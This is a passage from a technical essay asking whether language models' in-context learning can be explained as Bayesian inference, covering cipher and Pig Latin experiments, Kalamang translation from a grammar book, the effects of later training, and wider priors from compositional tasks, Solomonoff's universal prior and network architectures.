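If the model knew the cipher exactly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer. If its knowledge is imprecise, wrong answers remain possible, and the second factor favours common sentences. Suppose the coded letters are 100 times as probable given the correct sentence as given a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common. The wrong sentence is then 10 times as probable as the correct one.

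GPT-4's mistakes fit this description. Asked to decode a rot-12 message about something not planned from the beginning, it produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. Its accuracy on rot-13 fell from 51 percent for ordinary sentences to 13 percent for shuffled, improbable ones. A sentence's probability thus influences the answer much as a prior would, but only because the model hasn't fully learned the information the exact posterior would use.

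The study's best candidates for tasks outside the prior are invented versions of Pig Latin. One adds "-say" to words that begin with a vowel, a rule that doesn't occur in either text collection the researchers searched. In one example, GPT-4 correctly turned "of" into "ofsay" but turned "in" into "inay", the form used in a more common variant. Another invented version replaces "-ay" with "-uv" throughout. GPT-4 encoded 13 percent of sentences correctly in this version, compared with 39 percent in Pig Latin. A broader prior could include the task "apply whatever rule the prompt states", and then neither version would be a new task.

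Later results show that the frequency effect persisted after GPT-4. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o to encode English text in some prompts and decode it in others. When GPT-4o had to give only the answer, it was right 64 percent of the time for a shift of 3, 11 percent for a shift of 6 and 4 percent for a shift of 9.

### Translating from a grammar book

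Kalamang is a recently documented language with very little text online. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2024), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar book in the prompt and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. They reported that long-context models could do so, which looked like learning a language from a description.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book the models use. They separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives the chrF++ scores, which measure the overlap in characters and words between a translation and a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

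| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The whole book scored only 0.7 points higher than the best set of examples for translation into Kalamang, and 0.3 points lower for translation into English. The explanations alone doubled the score into Kalamang, but they added almost nothing to the examples. Aycock and colleagues found a similar pattern for Nepali and Guarani, which are less rare.

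A prompt full of Kalamang has negligible probability, but whether the task lies outside the prior again depends on how tasks are defined. If each task is translation between two particular languages, translating Kalamang is outside the prior, and exact Bayesian inference would treat it as the nearest familiar language and translate badly. If the task is "translate with the help of the material provided", it is inside the prior because the pretraining data includes bilingual glossaries and language textbooks, and the account predicts the improvement. It also predicts that explanations shouldn't hurt, because extra context never increases the expected log loss of exact inference on data from p.

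Neither version predicts that the examples make the explanations nearly redundant. The explanations may add little because web text rarely states a grammatical rule and then applies it to new sentences, so pretraining gives little reward for using such rules. Another possible reason is that they contain little that a translator needs, since the book describes the language for linguists and doesn't aim to teach it. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the example sentences alone, and it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang. The examples are therefore enough to explain Gemini's score in that direction.

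Kalamang is also becoming less suitable for such tests. Its dictionary dates from 2020 and its grammar from 2022, so newer models may have trained on both. Gemini's low scores without any material in the prompt suggest it had learned little of the language in training, but researchers would have to repeat that check for each new model.

### What later training changes

The Bayesian account concerns a model that has learned to predict its pretraining text. Developers usually train such a model further before releasing it, for example on instructions paired with good responses. If this further training also minimizes log loss, its target is also a posterior predictive, but under a different distribution of text. A prompt that was rare in pretraining may be common in the later data.

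Wei and colleagues could observe this change because PaLM exists with and without instruction tuning. The tuned version, Flan-PaLM, learned better from "foo" and "bar" labels, and at the smallest size it beat PaLM by 9.6 percentage points. But when all the labels were reversed, none of the Flan-PaLM models scored below chance, as they would have if they had followed the reversed labels. Instruction tuning therefore made arbitrary labels easier to learn and reversed labels harder to follow. The model that followed reversed labels best, text-davinci-002, belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family, so its behaviour may not reflect pretraining alone either. Developers can also fine-tune a model on arbitrary labels, which makes such prompts part of its training data.

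Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe the effect of later training as a change in the prior. They fitted a Bayesian formula to curves showing how the probability of the right answer grows with the number of examples. In small models they had trained on data like GINC's five tasks, enough fine-tuning on one task abruptly moved the fitted prior towards that task. The fit isn't strong evidence that the models are Bayesian, because a logistic curve with no prior fitted the original models slightly better. However, the Bayesian formula better predicted the rest of a curve from its beginning.

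Reinforcement learning departs further from pretraining because it rewards successful answers instead of accurate predictions of the next token, so the argument that training aims at the posterior predictive doesn't apply to it. Frequency counts from web text also don't show how often a task occurred during reinforcement learning. For example, Musawi and Lu noticed that GPT-4o wrote out its letter substitutions when decoding a cipher but not when encoding one, and they suspect that the cipher tasks in its training were mainly decoding.

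### What written reasoning changes

A model that writes out its reasoning can break an unfamiliar task into familiar steps. To decode the letter k with a shift of 2, it can write that k is the 11th letter, that 11 minus 2 is 9, and that the 9th letter is i. Each step uses familiar arithmetic or a familiar fact about the alphabet, even if the model has hardly ever seen a shift of 2.

GPT-4o tends to write out the substitutions only when decoding, which gives a rough measure of how much writing them out helps. The table shows its accuracy in Musawi and Lu's test when the prompt contained no examples and did not specify an answer format.

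| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode English text | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Encode English text | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Decode random words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode random words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

With English text, decoding may be more accurate partly because its output is a probable sentence, whereas the output of encoding is gibberish. With random words, both outputs are gibberish, and decoding is still far more accurate. On random words, GPT-4o is also no more accurate with the common shift of 3 than with the other shifts when it writes out its steps. Each percentage comes from only 25 texts, so the smaller differences mean little.

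*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports much higher scores across all 25 shifts. A model that could decode only shifts of 1, 3 and 13 would score at most 12 percent on its test. With a prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.2 percent, GPT-4o 79.5 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini between 93.6 and 98.4 percent. These models can clearly decode many rare shifts. But the test is easier because it uses single seven-letter words that are common in web text. A model that gets each letter right 99 percent of the time, independently, would decode 93 percent of seven-letter words but only 67 percent of 40-letter sentences.

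High accuracy can also hide an effect of frequency. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated five of their comparisons with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found similar scores on the common and rare versions. For acronyms, o1 scored 100 percent when joining the first letters of words and 99.9 percent when joining the second letters, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3 percent. But o1 used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, and also for the rarer of two ciphers. In the other three comparisons, it used almost the same number of tokens for both versions.

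The differences in accuracy came back when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When all the words began with "i", o1 sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better on rot-13 when the answer was improbable. Its accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47 to 92 percent across sentences of different probability. They suggest that o1 may favour probable text when it writes its reasoning or chooses between lines of reasoning.

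Written reasoning in familiar steps doesn't strengthen the guarantee that the pretraining loss provides, because the unusual prompt is still part of the text before each step. A step is easy only if the network uses the few lines that matter and isn't affected by how unusual the rest is. Bayes' rule would justify this if, under the pretraining distribution, the next step depended only on those lines. But the loss doesn't ensure that a network will behave this way after such rare text, so the success of written reasoning also depends on the network's inductive bias.

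## Can a wider prior bring new prompts back under the account?

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the prior in these examples was too narrow. A prompt is impossible, or a task is new, only relative to some list of tasks. Whether translating Kalamang is a new task, for example, depends on how the list defines a translation task. With a longer list, Bayes' rule gives a posterior again.

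Mixing any catch-all distribution into the prior gives every prompt positive probability. But if the original prior made a prompt impossible, the answer after it then comes entirely from the catch-all. Defending the account by widening the prior therefore requires a principled way to choose the wider prior. Researchers have tried to build one from reusable parts of tasks, the lengths of computer programs, and the network's architecture.

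### Tasks built from reusable parts

Suppose each training sequence alternates between two coins, one for odd-numbered tosses and one for even-numbered tosses. Each coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Training includes three of the four combinations equally often but never pairs tails with tails. Under a prior that includes only those three combinations, the prompt "tails, tails" has probability zero. A compositional prior treats the coins as independent, each equally likely to be the heads or tails type, so the missing combination has probability 1/4. After "tails, tails", all the posterior weight is on that combination, so the prediction is more tails.

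However, this prior no longer describes the training data. When the first toss is tails, the second is always heads in training, but the compositional prior gives heads a probability of 1/2. Its excess loss is log(4/3), or 0.29 nats per sequence, which is large enough for training to push a network away from this prior.

With more parts, this excess loss can become tiny. If tasks combine one of 100 operations with one of 100 output formats, and training includes all but one of the 10,000 combinations equally often, the excess loss is log(10,000/9,999), or about 0.0001 nats per sequence. Even if half of the combinations were missing, it would be log 2, or 0.69 nats per sequence, however long the sequences are. Training could easily leave such a small error uncorrected, especially if combining parts is easier to learn than memorizing which combinations occur.

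A combination missing from a large dataset like this one is almost certainly missing from the idealized source too, so the defender could not plausibly attribute its absence to chance. If the source combined the parts freely, the probability that a million sequences would all miss a given combination would be below 10⁻⁴³. Web text is harder to judge because its combinations vary enormously in frequency.

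Some combinations are missing from the training data because they make no sense. *Exploring a Bayesian View on Compositional and Counterfactual Generalization* (Reizinger and Krishnan, 2024) points out that compositional generalization does not account for whether an unseen combination is plausible. The paper restricts generalization to realistic combinations with a Bayesian prior and characterizes hallucinations in the same framework.

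Transformers can learn a prior with shared parts if the training data have that structure. In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, all rows of a 64-symbol Markov chain share a hidden preference for certain symbols. When a symbol appears for the first time, the prompt contains no examples of what follows it, but the other rows still reveal the shared preference. Eight-layer transformers used this information and came within 0.015 bits of exact Bayesian inference in every setting tested. A transformer trained on sources whose rows shared no preference predicted almost uniformly after a new symbol, as Bayes' rule requires.

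### Letting the prompt supply the prior

A network normally learns one prior in training and stores it in its weights. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small GPT-2-type transformer to infer its prior from the prompt instead. Each prompt begins with 20 example datasets, followed by the dataset the network has to predict, with special markers between datasets.

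In the simplest experiment, each of the 20 datasets contains 50 noisy examples of a different linear function with eight coefficients. All the functions in a prompt come from one population, in which every coefficient is Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The mean changes from prompt to prompt and lies between −8 and 8 in training. A Bayesian can therefore do hierarchical inference, estimating μ from the example datasets and then taking the resulting population as the prior for the final dataset.

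For means within the training range, the transformer closely matched hierarchical inference. Replacing the example datasets changed its prior without changing its weights. This is a concrete example of the defender's reply, because the tasks in a new prompt can come from a population absent from training, and Bayes' rule still predicts the network's response.

But μ has a prior of its own, which ends at 8. If the true mean is 10, the example datasets are enough to estimate it to within about 0.1, but exact hierarchical inference can't put it above 8. Its prediction before the first example of the final dataset then diverges by about 1.9 nats from that of a Bayesian who knows the true population. When Zhu and colleagues tested means outside the training range, the transformer came closer than hierarchical inference to the fully informed Bayesian, at least when the final dataset was short.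 They conjecture that the network can extrapolate to new priors. The wider prior explains the network's success with new populations inside the range, but outside it the network again does better than exact inference under its training prior.

### A prior over all programs

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, which covers every computable source. A source μ is computable if some program, run on a universal computer with a supply of random bits, prints sequences of symbols with the probabilities that μ gives them. The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The universal prior gives each source μ a weight w(μ) of at least 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves this minimum weight. The weights can add up to 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another.

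The resulting mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(x)

The prior includes every computable source. One of these is a fair die with one face per symbol, which gives every finite string positive probability, so no prompt is impossible under ξ.

The earlier bound on the cost of not knowing the task also applies here, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Since no term in the mixture is negative, the whole sum is at least as large as the term for the true source μ:

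ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Dividing μ(x) by ξ(x) and taking logarithms gives, for every sequence x that μ can produce,

log [μ(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The left side is the total extra log loss on x compared with a predictor that knows μ. Averaging over sequences from μ turns it into a KL divergence, and the chain rule splits that divergence into one term per token:

Σ_t E_μ [ KL( μ(· | x_<t) ‖ ξ(· | x_<t) ) ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

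Here x_<t is the sequence before token t. The total expected excess loss is at most K(μ) ln 2 nats, however long the sequence is. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states the same bound for total squared error, which is never larger than the total divergence in nats.

If the shortest program for a fair coin has 100 bits, the bound on the total loss is 69 nats. Exact inference with a prior that covers only the 1/3 and 2/3 coins loses about 0.059 nats per fair toss in the long run, so its total loss passes 69 nats after roughly 1,200 tosses. A universal prior therefore removes the permanent loss from misspecification for every computable source.

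### Which computer?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and hence on the universal computer chosen as a reference. For any two universal computers, there is a constant c such that K(μ) never differs by more than c bits between them, because a compiler of fixed length can translate programs for one into programs for the other. Changing computers therefore changes the bound by at most c ln 2 nats, which matters little over a long sequence.

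Over a short prompt, the choice of reference computer can decide the answer. Suppose two sources explain the prompt equally well but disagree about the next token. If their shortest programs have 200 and 210 bits on one computer, and the weights are proportional to 2^(−K), the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first. On another computer the lengths could be 210 and 200, which would reverse the odds. Choosing a reference computer is therefore a way of choosing a prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a related result for programs chosen at random. Under mild conditions, any computable way of choosing them that leaves every program possible gives the ordinary universal prior of some other computer. In their experiments, a different way of choosing programs produced 137 times as many interesting ones.

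The bound also assumes exact inference. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose expected loss on data from the universal mixture is within η bits of the minimum. On a particular source μ, its total squared error can be of the order of

K(μ) + η 2^(K(μ))

They prove that errors of this size occur for infinitely many sources. The proof uses a beginning that is rare under the mixture but certain under one source. If the beginning has probability 2⁻³⁰ under the mixture, or about one in a billion, a predictor can replace its next ten million predictions along that source with fair-coin guesses and add only about 0.01 bits to its expected loss.

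The same imperfection adds less than 0.01 to the total squared error when averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights. So a network can do well on a typical source and very badly on a rare one. A wider prior therefore only raises the probability of previously impossible prompts from zero to a negligible value.

Li and Teng propose giving important rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If η stays the same, the part of their bound due to imperfect training shrinks proportionally as the share grows. This works because it changes the pretraining distribution, whereas redescribing the old data with a wider prior leaves the network's training unchanged.

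Approximation also makes the choice of computer more important. If training uses one computer's prior and testing uses another's, Li and Teng's bound includes a term of order 4^c η, where c is the length in bits of a compiler between the two computers. For a compiler of only 50 bits, 4^c is about 10³⁰.

### Training on the output of random programs

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore trained networks on an approximation. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps, and used outputs of up to 256 symbols as training sequences.

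Networks of several architectures learned to predict these outputs fairly accurately, and larger networks did better. Loss rose with the length of the program behind a sequence. The researchers then tested the networks on tasks they had not chosen for training, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers' accuracy increased slightly, which suggests that some of what they had learned was useful on other tasks.

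In a separate test, all training sequences had 256 symbols and the test sequences had 1,024. Transformers failed to generalize to the longer sequences, even on simpler kinds of data, while LSTMs did best. The theoretical prior covers sequences of every length, but the training distribution stops at 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense. They also note that a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but that sampling such a program is extremely unlikely.

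The advantage of human text, by contrast, is that it contains the tasks people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the in-context abilities of large language models could be a sign that these models roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low prediction loss doesn't show that a model weights programs by their length, since statistical regularities can also produce it. Varied training data don't seem to be enough either, at least for small networks. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that small transformers could learn to predict several types of data well but generally transferred poorly to types missing from training.

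### Simplicity after impossible prompts

Mészáros and colleagues adapt Solomonoff's idea to ask how a model *should* continue an impossible prompt. The original method treats all data as one sequence, so the training data and the prompt would have to be joined. The researchers instead imagine an observer who has seen many texts from a language model. Someone else then writes a prompt that the model would never have produced, and the observer has to guess how the model would continue it.

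The observer's hypotheses are complete predictors. Each one specifies a next-token distribution after *every* prompt, including prompts that it would never generate itself. Call a predictor f, its prior weight ρ(f) and the training data D. The observer updates on the training data alone and then averages the predictions for the prompt s:

ρ(f | D) ∝ ρ(f) f(D)

q(y | s) = Σ_f ρ(f | D) f(y | s)

Mészáros and colleagues set ρ(f) to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that can approximate all of predictor f's next-token distributions. Since the posterior does not depend on the test prompt, the prediction does not require dividing by the prompt's probability and is defined even if that probability is zero.

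Suppose every training string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, and two predictors match the training distribution exactly. No training string begins with "abaa". Given that prompt, the first predictor adds two b's and the second stops immediately. If their shortest programs are 200 and 205 bits long respectively, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of adding b's. More training data will never change these odds.

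The choice of reference computer therefore matters more here than in Solomonoff's original theory, where the data eventually outweigh the prior. A different computer could easily reverse a five-bit difference, and then the preferred answer would be to stop. Mészáros and colleagues argue informally that their theory is consistent with rule extrapolation, since a model should follow the simplest explanation of its training data. They don't calculate the relevant program lengths, so the theory doesn't yet predict how often a network will satisfy the counting rule.

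### The architecture as a prior over predictors

The same two formulas apply if ρ comes from the network instead of a universal computer. Before training, a network has random weights, and each setting of the weights computes some predictor, so choosing the weights at random also chooses a predictor at random. Many settings compute nearly the same predictor, so some predictors are much more common than others. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite Mingard and colleagues, among others, for evidence that the common ones tend to be simple.

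Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, derive a bound for an ideal learner that averages over all settings of the weights by Bayes' rule. Let w be the prior probability of the settings whose predictions are close to the truth, with an average divergence of at most ε² bits per symbol. After n symbols, the learner's average excess loss per symbol is at most

ε² + (1/n) log₂(1/w)

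If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the second term is 0.001 bits after a million symbols. The number of weights in the network doesn't appear in the bound. log₂(1/w) corresponds to program length in Solomonoff's bound, but it measures simplicity relative to an architecture. Feder and colleagues argue that deep networks contain both very simple and very complex predictors by this measure, whereas in linear models all predictors are about equally complex.

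Applied to in-context learning, this gives inference on two levels. Training selects a predictor according to the architecture's prior and the training data, and that predictor then infers the task from the prompt. Feder and Urbanke use this framework to explain why data with hidden structure requires larger networks and longer training. The Bayesian predictor for such data is complex relative to the architecture, even if each source is easy to infer once the network has learned that predictor.

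The framework also explains why networks with the same architecture can make different predictions after impossible prompts. Suppose two predictors fit the training data equally well, but random initial weights produce the first three times as often as the second. If training sampled predictors from the posterior, three quarters of the networks that learned either one would learn the first, however much data they had seen. Each trained network would be a single draw from the posterior, so only an average over many networks would approximate the full Bayesian prediction.

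Ordinary training doesn't necessarily sample this way. Feder and colleagues connect their ideal learner to a form of gradient descent with added noise, combined with averaging over several networks. In the earlier matrix example, by contrast, the missing entry depended on the path gradient descent takes from small initial weights. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) designed a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalized well, but standard optimizers failed to find it from random initial weights. A prior meant to describe trained networks must therefore account for the optimizer as well as the architecture.

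### A prior that fits every model

A defender of the Bayesian account can describe any language model as Bayesian, given enough freedom to choose the prior. As explained earlier, a model's predictions are always the conditional probabilities of its own distribution over strings. If the prior puts all its weight on a single task with that distribution, the posterior predictive equals the model's prediction after every prompt.

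This works even for a model that learns backwards. Suppose that after h heads and t tails, a model predicts another head with probability

(t + 1) / (h + t + 2)

Suppose a predictor gives a tenth head a probability of only 1/11 after nine heads in a row. Its predictions still define a joint distribution over sequences of tosses, so they are exactly Bayesian under some prior.

The defender can even keep the original pretraining distribution p almost unchanged by mixing in a tiny share of the model's own distribution as the catch-all. After a prompt that is impossible under p, the mixture's prediction is exactly the model's own. Any response to such a prompt is therefore Bayesian under some distribution arbitrarily close to p, so a prior inferred from the model's behaviour after the fact doesn't rule out any response.

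The claim becomes testable if the defender adds an assumption about the tasks. One common assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples doesn't affect their joint probability. Tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias are exchangeable. Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*, which in the coin example means that the model's current probability of heads must equal the average of the probabilities of heads it would give after each possible outcome of the next toss, weighted by its current probability of that outcome.

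The backward learner fails this test. After one head, it gives the next toss a 1/3 probability of heads. If that toss is heads, its probability of heads on the following toss drops to 1/4, and if that toss is tails, it rises to 1/2. The weighted average is 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/12, not 1/3. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on the coin's bias passes. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 2/3, which becomes 3/4 after another head or 1/2 after a tail, and the weighted average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

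In *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on large language models. They report violations in three experiments and take them to falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The violations do count against Bayesian inference over exchangeable tasks. A defender could still respond that the prior should include tasks that aren't exchangeable, because order matters in ordinary text. But this response gives up a definite prediction, and the defender needs to replace it.

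### Stating the prior in advance

For compositional priors, the defender would have to list the parts and the permitted combinations before testing the model. This is easy when experimenters generate the data. Feder and Urbanke, for example, calculated how much a predictor should gain from knowing that a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, rather than anywhere between 0 and 1. The exact Bayesian advantage over 256 tosses was 2.290 bits, and a transformer trained on the two biases had an advantage of 2.293 bits over one trained on all biases.

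They also tested when the order of earlier tokens becomes useful. If all rows of a Markov chain are the same, the order carries no information, and taking it into account made the predictions of both exact Bayes and the transformer slightly worse. When the rows differed enough, using the order improved the prediction after 64 tokens by 0.262 bits for exact Bayes and 0.263 bits for the transformer. The transformer could have failed either test, because the researchers had specified the prior before measuring its behaviour. However, both tests used sources from the training family, so they support the Bayesian account but don't show that a wider prior explains responses to new tasks.

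Nobody has a comparable list of parts for web text. A defender can add the task of using a glossary to the list if a model translates Kalamang well, and leave out the task of applying a grammatical explanation if the model ignores one. The wider prior explains these results only if the same list also predicts how the model handles other unfamiliar material.

A defender of a universal prior would have to specify the reference computer. The K(μ) bound holds for any reference computer, but it limits only the total loss over a sequence and doesn't determine the answer to a particular short prompt. After an impossible prompt, the choice of computer would still matter even with unlimited training data. Since the exact predictions are uncomputable, a test would also need a specific approximation, such as Grau-Moya and colleagues' random programs with limits on running time and output length.

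The architecture's prior is easier to specify, since whoever trains the network chooses the distribution of its initial weights. Researchers could train many small networks, estimate how often each response to an impossible prompt occurs, and check the estimate on new random seeds, but correct predictions would show only that the behaviour is stable across seeds. A stronger test would calculate the frequencies from the initial distribution and Bayes' rule before training any network. Neither test would be practical for the largest language models, since developers can't afford the thousands of training runs needed for the first, and random weights would almost never fit the training data, as the second requires.

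Ujváry and colleagues rule out Bayesian explanations "using only the training data", which doesn't exclude priors like these. The same five researchers also proposed the Solomonoff-inspired prior for rule extrapolation. That prior favors one response to "abaa" because of program lengths, which the training strings don't determine. The strings also don't determine an architecture's preference for certain predictors, or a decision to combine parts that never occurred together. A wider prior can thus make a network's response to an impossible prompt Bayesian, but the response then depends on information that the pretraining distribution doesn't contain.
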